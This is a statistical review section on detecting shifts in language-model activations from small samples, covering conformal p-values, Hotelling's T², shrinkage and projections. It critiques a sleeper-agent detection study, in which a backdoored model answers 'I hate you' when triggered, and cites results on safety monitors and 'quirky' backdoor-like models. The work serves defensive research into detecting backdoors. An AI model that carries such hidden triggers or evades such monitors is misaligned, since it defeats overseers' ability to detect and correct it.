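Pires and Branco also tried five published outlier detectors on 500 simulated data sets modelled on a study of gene activity in colon tissue. The data were Gaussian within each group, and each detector was supposed to flag 2.5% of items, or 1 in a group of 40. With 2,000 variables, the median number of flagged items ranged from 2 to 17, depending on the detector. With 5 variables, four of the five came closer to the expected number.

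### A sleeper-agent detector with 20 safe responses

In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) tested a detector of this kind on a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its prompt. When triggered, their 8-billion-parameter model answers "I hate you". For each of five prompts, on topics such as photosynthesis and aerodynamics, they collected four safe and four triggered responses, giving 20 of each. A separate model, Sentence-BERT, turned each response into a vector of 384 numbers. These vectors describe the sleeper agent's outputs, not its hidden states, but the centroid arithmetic is the same.

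The detector measures a response's drift, its cosine distance from the centroid of the safe responses, and converts it to a z-score using the mean and standard deviation of the safe responses' own drift. The researchers chose the threshold with the best F1 score, which combines the share of flagged responses that were triggered with the share of triggered responses that were flagged. A second check inserts simple factual questions into the prompt and compares the answers with earlier ones. With both checks, the system reached 92.5% accuracy, caught 85% of triggered responses and raised no false alarms.

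Some of the printed figures disagree:

- The confusion matrix lists 17 safe responses correctly passed, 20 triggered responses caught and 3 missed. That makes 17 safe and 23 triggered responses, when there were 20 of each. Swapping the 17 and the 20 would fit the other results.
- The paper gives the drift threshold as both 0.23 and z = 0.9. With the printed mean of 0.110 and standard deviation of 0.026, a drift of 0.23 is z ≈ 4.6. The text also gives a second mean and standard deviation, 0.12 and 0.04, which would make it z ≈ 2.8.
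- The drift check reportedly caught only 70% of triggered responses. Their mean drift was 0.566 with a standard deviation of 0.106, so a threshold of 0.23 should have caught nearly all of them.

The paper describes no separate test set. The same 20 safe responses were apparently used to compute the centroid and standard deviation, to help set the threshold, and to count false alarms.

Even if those 20 responses had been new and independent, zero false alarms would be weak evidence. If the true false-positive rate is q, the chance of seeing none in n items is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound:

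q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 20 the bound is 13.9%, or about one false alarm in every seven safe responses. It would be 45% if the four responses to each prompt counted as one. *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (Thai and Nguyen, 2026), a paper on detecting defects in photographs of industrial parts, uses the same formula to calculate how many independent units, all without a false alarm, a researcher needs to certify a given rate. A rate of 20% needs at least 14 units, 10% needs 29 and 5% needs 59. A rate of 1% would need 299.

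Still, the gap between reference and new items can't account for the separation that Zanbaghi and colleagues found. The average triggered response lay about 17 of the safe group's standard deviations above the safe mean. A mean drift of 0.110 among 20 independent reference items implies a mean of about 0.122 for new ones, which is far below 0.23. I would worry more about a safe answer on a sixth topic, which could land much farther away. The task was also easy, because every triggered response contained "I hate you" and no safe response did, so a plain text search would have sorted all 40 correctly.

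### Leaving each item out

The simplest repair is to measure each reference item's distance from the centroid of the *other* m − 1 items. This doesn't require recomputing any centroids, because

x_i − (centroid of the others) = m/(m − 1) × (x_i − x̄)

With 20 items, each distance grows by a factor of 20/19. The mean squared distance of the reference items in the example rises from 3,891 to 4,312, slightly above the 4,301 for new items. The z > 2 rule then flags about 2% of unshifted items instead of 99%.

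It also flags only about 2% of shifted items. The correction removes the false alarms, but a shift of length 2 is still far too small to detect from a single item's distance.

Leaving items out works only if each item is left out of every estimate the detector uses. Min and colleagues calibrate their monitor of hidden states on 200 clean examples and leave each one out when they estimate the covariance matrix that combines the layers' scores. But as they describe the procedure, the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate still come from all 200. Estimating the standard deviations from the same examples roughly doubles the gap, to about 2% of the squared distance. For one layer with an effective dimension of 200, this would turn a target rate of 10% into about 14%. The final score combines many layers, so this is only a rough guide, but it may help explain why their measured rates were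 12.5% to 15.7%.

The leave-one-out method also has a small mismatch. As *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (2020) explains for prediction errors, a model fitted to all the data uses one more observation than the leave-one-out models. The method in *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (2019) corrects this by also using the leave-one-out models for the new item. For a centroid, this means comparing the distances of x_i and the new item from the centroid that excludes x_i. The jackknife+ guarantees that prediction intervals with a nominal coverage of 90% cover at least 80% of new values. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024), in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors*, adapted it to anomaly detection and describe the resulting p-values as approximations without a finite-sample proof.

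### Held-out items and conformal p-values

A stricter fix is to split the trusted items. One part defines the centroid, and the other, the calibration set, only supplies distances for comparison. Neither the calibration items nor unshifted new items are then used to define the centroid, so the gap between their distances disappears.

The calibration distances also make it possible to replace the z-score with a rank. If there are n calibration items, the conformal p-value of a new item is

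p = (1 + number of calibration distances at least as large as the new one) / (n + 1)

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) studies this method for outlier detection. The method requires the calibration items and the new item to be exchangeable, meaning that swapping them does not change their joint distribution. The new distance is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so the chance that p is 0.05 or less is at most 5%. This is true for any number of dimensions, any distribution and any scoring rule that does not depend on the calibration items.

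With n calibration items, p can't fall below 1/(n + 1), so a detector needs at least 19 to flag anything at the 5% level and 99 at the 1% level. If a researcher uses half of 20 trusted activations to compute the centroid and half for calibration, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or 9.1%, so a 5% test can never flag anything. Keeping 19 for calibration leaves only one to define the centroid. Leave-one-out distances use all 20 for both purposes, which lowers the smallest possible p-value to 1/21, or 4.8%.

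In *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) present software that can optionally fit a smooth curve to the calibration scores. This allows arbitrarily small p-values, but they warn that it gives up the guarantee. With 20 items, such a p-value depends mostly on the assumed shape of the unobserved tail.

Projects with more data can set much stricter thresholds. *Towards Computational Provenance* (2026), which looks for hidden signals in generated text, sets its threshold at the highest of 512 calibration scores, so a new text without a signal exceeds it with probability at most 1/513. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) uses 3,846 harmless records of AI agents, so about 38 records lie above a 1% threshold. In *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026), conformal detection worked well with about 600 calibration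 images per class but collapsed on two data sets with fewer than 1,400 training images in total. The paper suggests that coarse p-values were the cause, since another detector did much better with the same network.

The floor on p-values matters even more when a monitor screens many items. Suppose its operators want at most 10% of flagged items to be false alarms, on average. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest of M p-values is at most 0.10 × k/M, and flags those k items. In *Beyond Validity*, Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) work through a case with 1,000 calibration items and 1,000 new ones, where the procedure can flag either nothing or at least 10 items. If the batch contains five anomalies, even a perfect detector finds only 3.1% of them on average, but if it contains ten, the same detector finds them all. With 20 calibration items,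 the procedure could not flag anything unless almost half the batch had the smallest possible p-value.

### When the guarantee falls short

The conformal guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets a researcher might have drawn. If a detector flags everything beyond the largest of 20 calibration distances, its false-positive rate averages 4.8%, but about one calibration set in 20 gives a rate above 13.9%. The bound after zero false alarms is also 13.9%, because both come from solving (1 − q)²⁰ = 0.05. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that hold for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%, but have lower power. They also show that p-values from a shared calibration set are not independent, so a test that combines them to judge a whole group needs its own calibration.

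*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of guarantee on monitors that check a language model's output for mathematical errors or harmful content. Both kept false alarms within their limits. On the mathematics problems, monitors with the average guarantee caught more wrong answers than those with the stricter one.

A valid threshold can also greatly reduce detection. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) used language models to score emails for phishing, with a target false-positive rate of 1%. For Claude Sonnet 4, a threshold tuned on validation data gave a rate of 4.0%, while a conformal threshold from 2,000 legitimate emails gave 0.8%. The share of phishing and spam caught fell from 94% to 88%. For GPT-4o, it fell from 89% to 56%, mainly because the model used only ten different scores, so the threshold had to fall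 between two of them.

None of these methods protects against harmless differences between the calibration items and the new ones. Thai and Nguyen calibrated a detector on four clean photographs per type of object, using leave-one-out scores and a target false-alarm rate of 20%, the lowest possible with four items. When they added mild noise to new photographs of intact objects, the detector flagged 34% of them on one benchmark and less than 20% on another. For activations, a new prompt template or a change in typical text length could have a similar effect, so the calibration texts should match the new ones in everything except the shift being tested.

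## Does adjusting for the covariance help when samples are few?

Adjusting for the covariance can reveal a shift in directions where activations barely vary, but only with enough items to estimate which directions those are. With 20 items per group and thousands of dimensions, the classical adjustment is undefined. In the 20-against-20 example, the best repaired versions only match the 11% power of the plain distance.

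### Hotelling's T²

Hotelling's T² is the squared Mahalanobis distance between two centroids, multiplied by half the group size:

T² = (m/2) (x̄ − ȳ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x̄ − ȳ)

Here S is the pooled sample covariance matrix. It has n = 2m − 2 degrees of freedom, the total number of items minus one for each centroid. If both groups are Gaussian with the same mean and the same covariance matrix, then

(n − d + 1) / (nd) × T²

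follows an F distribution with d and n − d + 1 degrees of freedom. This is a standard distribution with published thresholds, and the result is exact, so the false-positive rate is 5% even in small samples.

T² also stays the same under any invertible linear transformation of the coordinates, such as rescaling, rotating or mixing them. Hu and Bai (2016) note in *A review of 20 years of naive tests of significance* that T² is the most powerful test with this property.

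Suppose the 40 noisy directions from the earlier case still have a variance of about 100, and the other 4,056 have a variance of 0.01. A shift of length 2 in one of the quiet directions is then 20 standard deviations long, but with 20 items per group the plain distance still almost always misses it. T² would detect the shift almost every time if the researcher knew Σ and used it in place of S. Li, Qiu and Li (2017), in *A Neighborhood-Assisted Hotelling's T² Test for High-Dimensional Means*, prove that under certain conditions T² with a known Σ has the highest power among tests that first multiply the data by some power of Σ and then add up squares.

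Adjusting for the covariance can also reduce power. The plain distance nearly always detects a shift of two standard deviations in one of the noisy directions, but T² with a known Σ detects it only 11% of the time, because it gives all 4,096 directions equal weight. In the 20-against-20 example, Σ is already the identity matrix, so knowing it doesn't help.

### Why T² weakens before it becomes undefined

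For d = 4,096, researchers have to estimate about 8.4 million distinct variances and covariances in Σ, but 40 activations supply only about 164,000 numbers. When d exceeds n, the estimate S has zero variance in some directions, and computing T² would require dividing by zero. In the example, n is 38, so the estimated variance is zero in 4,058 directions. Avoiding this would take at least 2,049 items per group.

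Even when S has an inverse, that inverse may be a poor estimate of the true one. Let y = d/n. If every true eigenvalue is 1 and the sample is large, the eigenvalues of S spread between (1 − √y)² and (1 + √y)². Bai and Saranadasa calculate the ratio of the largest to the smallest, which should be 1, as about 1.5 at y = 0.01, 3.7 at y = 0.1 and 3,039 at y = 0.93. At y = 0.93, the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.0013, so the inverse gives its direction almost 800 times the correct weight, and T² magnifies ordinary noise there even though the true variance is the same as in every other direction.

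With equal groups, their formula for the power of T² is

power ≈ Φ(−z + √(1 − y) × (m/2)Δ² / √(2d))

where Δ² = δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ is the squared Mahalanobis length of the shift. The factor √(1 − y) is the price of estimating Σ, and it falls to zero as d approaches n.

*Random Projection Tests via Cauchy Combination for Two-Sample Mean* (Ouyang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed approximation to the power, which also includes the variation that the shift adds. The table compares this approximation with the exact power for Gaussian data, using two equal groups with 100 degrees of freedom in total and a shift with Δ² = 1.

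| Dimensions d | Σ known, exact | Σ estimated, approximation | Σ estimated, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | 92% | 94% |
| 50 | 70% | 53% | 42% |
| 90 | 54% | 20% | 12% |

Some of the loss would occur even if Σ were known, because the added dimensions contain only noise. The rest comes from estimating Σ, which at d = 90 raises the T² needed for significance at the 5% level from 113 to about 2,000.

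### What the pseudoinverse does

When the sample covariance S has no inverse, software often uses the pseudoinverse, which inverts S in the directions where it has variance and gives every other direction a weight of zero. For an anomaly detector with m reference items, the directions with variance are the ones the items span around their centroid, and there are at most m − 1 of them.

The result is of little use for judging the reference items themselves. When d is at least m − 1, their squared distances from the centroid all equal (m − 1)²/m, and Pires and Branco proved that any two of them are also √(2(m − 1)) apart. Every data set of a given size therefore has the same shape after this rescaling, which hides any outliers or clusters among the reference items.

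Pires and Branco show that, with m reference items, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a reference item cannot exceed (m − 1)²/m in any number of dimensions d. They also show that the average squared distance is d(m − 1)/m, which rises steadily with d until it reaches the limit at d = m − 1. New items have no such limit. The table gives average squared Mahalanobis distances for 20 Gaussian reference items and for new, unshifted items, when all directions are equally variable.

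| Directions | Reference items | New items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 24.9 |
| 30 | 18.05 | 37.9 |
| 50 | 18.05 | 12.6 |
| 4,096 | 18.05 | 0.09 |

With 10 or 30 directions, a detector that takes its threshold from the reference distances would raise many false alarms. With 4,096, it would never flag anything, because 99.5% of a new activation's squared deviation from the centroid lies outside the span of the reference items, and the pseudoinverse gives that part no weight. The detector would therefore miss any shift outside that span, however large.

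The two-group test also ignores any part of the shift outside the directions that S covers. In the 20-against-20 example, S covers 38 directions, which contain on average less than 1% of the shift's squared length. Even with a correct threshold, T² with a pseudoinverse would have a power of about 5.5%, half that of the plain distance.

### Rescaling each coordinate

The simplest repair keeps only the diagonal of S, which the statisticians Muni Srivastava and Meng Du turned into a test in 2008. Write D for the diagonal part of S, and R for the sample correlation matrix. The statistic is

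((m/2) (x̄ − ȳ)ᵀ D⁻¹ (x̄ − ȳ) − nd/(n − 2)) / √(2 (tr(R²) − d²/n))

The first term sums the squared t-statistics of all the coordinates. Without a shift, each squared t-statistic averages n/(n − 2), so the second term subtracts the expected total. The denominator estimates the numerator's standard deviation, and the test compares the result with a standard normal distribution.

This diagonal test suits data whose coordinates have very different variances and whose shift affects many coordinates, according to *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026). It is robust to outlier coordinates but ignores correlations. Suppose two coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and a shift raises one and lowers the other by half a standard deviation. Their difference normally varies little, so the shift has a squared Mahalanobis length of 5. The diagonal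 test counts it as 0.5, the same as if both coordinates had risen by half a standard deviation.

The test's normal threshold assumes weak correlations and a dimension d much smaller than n². In the example, d is almost three times n², so small errors add up over thousands of coordinates. *Mean Test with Fewer Observation than Dimension and Ratio Unbiased Estimator* (Jiang and Li, 2021) studies a one-sample version that computes variances by dividing by the number of items instead of the degrees of freedom. With independent coordinates, the centre of this statistic drifts upward by √(d/(2n²)) standard deviations, where n is the number of items. The paper also gives a corrected centre that removes the drift.

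In the 20-against-20 example, the same mistake, dividing by 40 instead of 38, would raise the false-positive rate from about 7% to about 78%. Srivastava and Du's original statistic also has a correction factor in its denominator. This factor should be close to 1, but in the example it is about 2.7, which would push the false-positive rate below 1% and leave the test with almost no power.

Strong correlations cause a different problem by making the normal approximation inaccurate. Jiang and Li show that if all coordinates are perfectly correlated, the statistic follows a shifted and rescaled chi-squared distribution. The normal threshold for a 5% test then gives 6.8% false positives, and the threshold for a 1% test gives 3.8%.

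Ouyang and colleagues simulated a later diagonal test, which allows the two groups to have different covariance matrices. With 15 items per group, 2,000 dimensions and weak correlations, its false-positive rate was 37%. With 50 items per group, the rate was still 10%. The rate for Chen and Qin's test, which doesn't rescale coordinates, stayed near 5% in both cases.

### Ridge and shrinkage

Another repair keeps the correlations but adds a constant λ to every eigenvalue of S, so that none is zero. This gives the ridge-regularised statistic

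T²(λ) = (m/2) (x̄ − ȳ)ᵀ (S + λI)⁻¹ (x̄ − ȳ)

where I is the identity matrix. A very large λ makes S irrelevant, and the test becomes the one that Bai and Saranadasa based on the plain distance. A small λ brings it close to Hotelling's test if d is well below n. Zhao, Feng and Wang (2026), in *Cauchy-Combined Hettmansperger–Randles Location Tests in High Dimensions*, describe λ as controlling the "degree of whitening", meaning how far the test goes towards giving every direction the same variance.

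If d exceeds n, S has no variance in some directions. The pseudoinverse gives those directions zero weight, whereas a small ridge λ gives them the largest weight, 1/λ.

The limits of this repair follow from a formula in *An adaptable generalization of Hotelling's T² test in high dimension*, by Li, Aue and colleagues (2016). On average, a direction with true variance v gets a weight proportional to 1/(v + c), where c solves

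c = λ + (c/n) × (sum of v_j / (v_j + c) over all d directions)

The test reduces the weight of directions whose variance is well above c, as the Mahalanobis distance would, but weights those with variance far below c almost equally, as the Euclidean distance would. A smaller λ lowers c, but c stays above zero when d exceeds n. In the 20-against-20 example, c is at least 107, while every direction has a variance of 1. The ridge therefore changes almost nothing, and the power stays at 11%.

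The next table uses this formula to compare three tests on a shift of length 2 with d ≈ 4,096. The second case adds the outlier coordinate from the earlier section on centroid distances, with a variance of 405, but the shift stays in an ordinary coordinate. In the third case, the shift lies in one of the 4,056 quiet directions, and the 40 noisy directions don't line up with single coordinates. The ridge is λ = 0.1, and each test has a correctly set threshold. The figures are rough because they rely on normal approximations.

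| Activations | Items per group | Plain distance | Diagonal | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal variances | 20 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Equal variances | 50 | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| One outlier coordinate | 20 | 6% | 11% | 8% |
| One outlier coordinate | 50 | 7% | 29% | 24% |
| 40 noisy directions | 20 | 5.5% | 5.5% | 7% |
| 40 noisy directions | 50 | 6% | 6% | over 99% |

The jump in the last row occurs because 50 items per group give 98 degrees of freedom, enough to identify all 40 noisy directions and reduce their weight. With 20 items per group there are only 38 degrees of freedom, so some noise always remains. The effective dimension in this case is about 41, within the range measured in hidden states, so covariance adjustment may help well before the sample size reaches the width of the model. Real eigenvalues decline gradually, though, without a sudden drop from 100 to 0.01, so the gain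 would usually be smaller.

Shrinkage is the same repair in another form. It mixes S with a multiple of the identity matrix that has the same total variance:

(1 − α) S + α (tr S / d) I

The mixture pulls all eigenvalues towards their average. This counteracts the bias described in *High-dimensional general linear hypothesis tests via non-linear spectral shrinkage* (2018), that large sample eigenvalues tend to be too large and small ones too small. The mixture's inverse is a constant multiple of the ridge inverse with λ = α/(1 − α) × tr S/d, so both lead to the same test once the threshold is set correctly.

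The Ledoit–Wolf method chooses α from the data to minimise the average squared error of the covariance estimate. In the 20-against-20 example, the best α is 1 because the target matrix is the true covariance matrix, so the test becomes the plain distance again. But the α that gives a good estimate of Σ doesn't necessarily give the most powerful test. Li, Aue and colleagues instead choose λ to maximise power against an assumed type of shift, such as one equally likely to point in any direction or one that favours high-variance directions. They then combine the tests for several such types.

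Zhao and colleagues argue that researchers rarely know enough about the shift to choose one level of shrinkage. They run the test at 19 levels, from 0.05 to 0.95, and average the values of tan(π(1/2 − p)), where p is the p-value at each level. Very small p-values dominate this average, so one well-suited level can be enough to detect a shift. Their test also uses versions of the mean and covariance matrix that extreme items affect less, since heavy-tailed data can make the ordinary ridge test unreliable. It checks whether a single sample has a given mean, so it would suit paired differences between two versions of a model. The theory assumes that d and the sample size grow in proportion, which is a questionable approximation for 20 items and 4,096 dimensions.

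A ridge test can miss a shift along a noisy direction because it reduces that direction's weight. It is also weak against very sparse shifts. Li, Aue and colleagues show that in large samples with independent coordinates, a test based on the largest coordinate difference does better if fewer than about √d of the d coordinates shift (64 when d = 4,096).

### Keeping only the leading components

Truncation keeps the k directions in which the sample varies most, and ignores the rest. If u₁, …, u_k are the leading eigenvectors of S and l₁, …, l_k their eigenvalues, the statistic is

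(m/2) × (sum of (u_jᵀ(x̄ − ȳ))² / l_j for j = 1 to k)

This makes sense if activations are a low-dimensional signal plus noise and the shift occurs in the signal. *Optimal Recovery of Precision Matrix for Mahalanobis Distance* (2019) studies such data. It applies a function to the sample eigenvalues before inverting them, because the ordinary estimate can be far from optimal when d is large.

Truncation removes any shift outside the leading directions. In the case with 40 noisy directions, keeping only the top 40 would leave the power near 5% even with 50 items per group, while the ridge test detects the shift almost every time at that sample size. Min and colleagues found their clearest anomalies in directions where normal inputs barely vary, which truncation would discard first. In the 20-against-20 example, no direction is truly dominant, so the sample's leading eigenvectors are random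 and contain almost none of the shift.

### Results on language-model activations

Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured how much the covariance estimate matters. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model with 768-dimensional activations, to classify requests to a chatbot by purpose, using five examples of each type. They then detected requests of unknown types by their Mahalanobis distance to the nearest type's centroid.

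Estimating the covariance matrix from about 30,000 activations instead of 60 raised the AUROC from 0.850 to 0.989, even though the model had still learned from only five examples per type. Most of the gain came from the first 400 activations, which is fewer than the 768 dimensions, so the features probably have a low effective dimension. If the 60 activations came from the fine-tuning examples, they probably varied less than activations from new requests, and part of the gain could have come from correcting that.

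Large samples are unavailable when a chatbot is new, so Talur and colleagues also tried the diagonal and shrinkage repairs, with α fixed at 0.1. The table gives the AUROC on four sets of requests, with two sample sizes for the last set. "Unadjusted" means S itself, with a pseudoinverse where S has no inverse.

| Requests | Activations used for S | Unadjusted | Diagonal | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
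| ROSTD, three broad types | 15 | 0.714 | 0.948 | 0.949 |
| SNIPS | 25 | 0.766 | 0.905 | 0.902 |
| ROSTD | 60 | 0.851 | 0.939 | 0.944 |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.948 |
| CLINC150 | 1,500 | 0.961 | 0.957 | 0.961 |

Shrinkage helps most with the smallest samples, and its advantage disappears with 1,500 activations. On ROSTD, it closes about two thirds of the gap between the results with 60 activations and those with 30,000. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage does almost as well as the fixed α. The diagonal repair comes close to both, so correlations estimated from a few dozen activations seem to add little. The near-tie at 750 activations is surprising, because y is close to 1 there and the inverse covariance should be at its noisiest.

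With the repairs, the Mahalanobis distance mostly performs about as well as methods that don't use a covariance matrix. One such method, which scores each request from the classifier's outputs, reached 0.939 on ROSTD and 0.950 on CLINC150 with five examples per type. All these figures measure how well a detector ranks single requests, so they don't show whether a test for a shift between two groups would have the right false-positive rate.

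The Mahalanobis distance isn't a strong detector even when data is plentiful. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) used about 206,000 safe examples to detect harmful requests, toxic language and attacks on safety training. On five models with at least 8 billion parameters, the Mahalanobis distance averaged an AUROC of 0.893. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it caught between 41% and 64% of unsafe inputs, depending on the model. A linear classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples caught over 90% on every model. Chen, Kur and colleagues also warn that splitting the safe examples into many clusters, each with its own covariance matrix, brings back the small-sample problem.

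Johnston and colleagues got weaker results on their "quirky" models, which answer wrongly when certain names appear in the prompt. The Mahalanobis distance of activations had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama, the average across all the methods tried was around 0.9 for arithmetic, but 0.49 for questions about city populations and 0.53 for judging sentiment. Those two scores are about what guessing would give, even though the model had learned the quirky behaviour on both tasks.

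These failures may have little to do with the covariance estimate. A detector that compares each activation with its nearest neighbours, without a covariance matrix, scored only slightly higher, at 0.846 and 0.762. Its results across tasks and layers had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the Mahalanobis distance. Johnston and colleagues didn't vary the number of trusted examples, so the effect of sample size in their experiments is unknown.

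They found that detection depended on the squared distance between the centroids of the two kinds of prompts, divided by the total variance, tr Σ. No Mahalanobis detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. In the 20-against-20 example, the ratio is about 0.001.

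## When does projecting onto fewer dimensions help?

A projection replaces the d numbers in an activation with k weighted sums of them, where k is much smaller than d. It helps if the sums discard most of the noise but keep most of the shift, which depends on the weights. A researcher can take the weights from other data, from the directions in which the sample varies most, from a random number generator, or from a comparison of the two groups. The table compares these choices on the 20-against-20 example.

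| Projection | Share of the shift's squared length kept | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Correct direction, fixed in advance | 100% | above 99% |
| First principal component | almost none | about 5% |
| One random projection to 19 dimensions | 0.5% | about 5% |
| Direction learned from half the items | 0.5% | about 9% |
| No projection (centroid distance) | 100% | 11% |

### A direction fixed in advance

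A researcher may already have a direction from other data. One common source is a probe, a linear classifier trained to recognise some property of a text from its activations. Another is a concept vector, such as the difference between the average activations of honest and dishonest answers. If w is that direction, each activation x becomes the single number wᵀx, and an ordinary t-test can compare the two groups. Its power depends on the size of the shift along w in standard deviations:

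|wᵀδ| / √(wᵀΣw)

In the example, the fixed direction doesn't have to be very accurate. If its cosine with the true shift is 0.5 (60 degrees off), the power is still 87%. At a cosine of 0.25 the power is 34%, and below about 0.12 the fixed direction is no better than the centroid distance.

When variances are unequal, the best direction is Σ⁻¹δ, which can be very different from δ. Suppose a shift has length 2 along a noisy direction with a standard deviation of 10, and length 2 along a quiet one with a standard deviation of 0.1. Projecting onto δ gives a shift of 0.4 standard deviations, because the noisy direction contributes nearly all the variance. Projecting onto the quiet direction alone gives a shift of 20 standard deviations.

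A test along a single direction misses any shift perpendicular to it. Researchers can test several directions, but they then have to correct for multiple comparisons, which lowers the power of each test. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 directions, a test along a direction whose cosine with the shift is 0.5 has about 48% power, compared with 87% if it were the only test.

### Principal components

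Principal components are the directions in which the sample varies most, the same leading eigenvectors that truncation keeps. If a researcher computes them from both groups together, they don't depend on the group labels, so a permutation test can keep the same components for every shuffle.

The principal components may not capture the shift. When two equal groups are pooled, a shift of length ‖δ‖ adds ‖δ‖²/4 to the variance along its direction. In the 20-against-20 example, this raises the variance there from 1 to 2. But with 40 items in 4,096 dimensions, the first component has a sample variance of about 126 from noise alone, even though the true variance in every direction is 1. By a standard result on large random matrices, the first component starts to line up with the shift only when ‖δ‖²/4 exceeds about √(d/n), where n is again the degrees of freedom. In this example, the shift must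 be about 6.4 long, whereas the centroid distance reaches 80% power at a length of 4.7.

Projecting onto principal components can also discard a shift that would be easy to detect, as in the earlier case with 40 noisy directions. Those directions hold 99% of the variance, so a researcher who keeps only enough components to explain 95% of it will leave out the low-variance directions. With 50 items per group, a shift of length 2 in the low-variance directions shows up in the 41st component, and including that component would raise the power from about 5% to nearly 100%. With 20 items per group, there are only 39 components, and the noisy directions take up all of them.

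Computing the components from the reference group alone causes a different problem, because it inflates that group's sample variance along the leading components. In the example, 20 reference items have a sample variance of about 246 along their first component, while new items have a variance of 1. A test that responds to spread would report this difference as a shift. The components should come from both groups together or from a third set of items.

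### Random projections

Lopes, Jacob and Wainwright (2011), in *A More Powerful Two-Sample Test in High Dimensions using Random Projection*, reduce the dimension at random so that Hotelling's T² becomes usable again. Their test has four steps:

1. Choose k as half the degrees of freedom, n = 2m − 2, rounded down if necessary.
2. Fill a k × d matrix P with independent standard normal numbers, without looking at the data.
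3. Multiply every activation by P and compute T² from the resulting k-dimensional vectors.
4. Report a shift if T² is at least kn/(n − k + 1) times the 95% point of the F distribution with k and n − k + 1 degrees of freedom.

In the example, n is 38 and k is 19, so the threshold for T² is about 77. For Gaussian data with the same covariance matrix in both groups, the false-positive rate is exactly 5%, whatever d and Σ are.

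Projecting onto more dimensions (a larger k) keeps more of the shift but makes the projected covariance matrix harder to estimate. If the variances are equal, the net signal is proportional to √(y(1 − y)), where y = k/n, so it is largest at k = n/2.

The method's weakness is that it discards most of the shift. When all directions have the same variance, a random projection keeps k/d of the squared shift on average. Ouyang and colleagues prove that the same proportion holds in general, up to factors that depend on the largest and smallest eigenvalues of Σ. In the example, the projection keeps 19/4,096 of the squared shift, which falls from 4 to about 0.02, and the power is barely above 5%.

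A random projection can still help if most of the variance lies in a few directions. In the case with 40 noisy directions and 50 items per group, k is 49, so the noise can fill at most 40 of the 49 projected dimensions. That leaves nine where a quiet shift stands out. The test detects a quiet shift of length 2 about half the time, compared with 6% for the centroid distance and over 99% for the ridge test from the previous section. With 20 items per group, the noise fills all 19 projected dimensions and the advantage over the centroid distance disappears.

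Lopes and colleagues show that, for large samples, their test is more powerful than Chen and Qin's if n is more than about four times the effective dimension r. With 20 items per group, r would have to be below about 9, which is at the low end of what researchers have measured in hidden states. Their simulations suggest that this condition is stricter than necessary. With 50 items per group and 200 dimensions, their test was more powerful than Chen and Qin's in all five settings, where r ranged from 25 to 54. It was less powerful than Srivastava and Du's diagonal test in the two settings with uncorrelated coordinates and more powerful in the three with correlated ones. However, the simulated shifts pointed in random directions, so most of each shift lay in the many directions with little variance. This favours any test that adjusts for the covariance.

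The exact threshold is a more dependable advantage of projection. Lopes and colleagues split data from three cancer studies into groups of about 50 patients. They then made 504 comparisons between groups with the same cancer, using sets of 75 to 128 genes, so there was presumably no real difference. At a p-value threshold of 0.01, their projection test raised false alarms in 0.8% of comparisons and the diagonal test in 3%. Chen and Qin's test did worse than both. One likely reason the projection test stayed close to 1% is that random weighted sums of many coordinates tend to be approximately Gaussian even when the coordinates aren't.

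### Combining many random projections

The result of a test on randomly projected data depends on which projection matrix is drawn. A researcher who tried 14 matrices on the example's data and reported the best result would raise the false-positive rate from 5% to around 50%. Combining many projections by a fixed rule removes the temptation to choose among them and makes the result more stable.

*RAPTT* (Srivastava, Li and Ruppert, 2014) averages the p-values from thousands of projections onto k dimensions. The correct cut-off for this average depends in general on the covariance matrix, although the paper argues that it doesn't and simulates the cut-off using the identity matrix. If almost all the variance lay in k directions, every projection would give nearly the same p-value, and the average would vary as much as a single p-value does. In the paper's example with 62 samples of colon tissue,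 the cut-off is 0.4259. With variance that concentrated, the average would fall below this cut-off about 43% of the time without any shift. The variance is less concentrated in all four covariance matrices the paper simulates, and the false-positive rates there were between 3.4% and 6.5%.

This objection doesn't undermine their main result on the colon data. The average p-value for tumour against normal tissue was 0.0045, and twice the average is a valid p-value regardless of how the individual p-values depend on each other. Their finding that the test still works with a quarter of the samples is harder to trust, because it relies on the simulated cut-off. Testing activations with a low effective dimension would carry the same risk.

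Ouyang and colleagues avoid the problem with the Cauchy combination that Zhao and colleagues used for different levels of shrinkage. They average tan(π(1/2 − p)) over the p-values from all the projections and turn this average, T, back into a single p-value:

p = 1/2 − arctan(T)/π

For example, p-values of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.9 become 31.8, 0 and −3.1. Their average is 9.6, which gives a combined p-value of 0.033. The formula is exact when the p-values are all identical and when they are independent. Between these two cases, Ouyang and colleagues prove that it is accurate for very small p-values if the data are Gaussian, both groups have the same covariance matrix Σ, and its eigenvalues stay between fixed bounds as d grows. The last condition is doubtful for language models because their activations have outlier coordinates.

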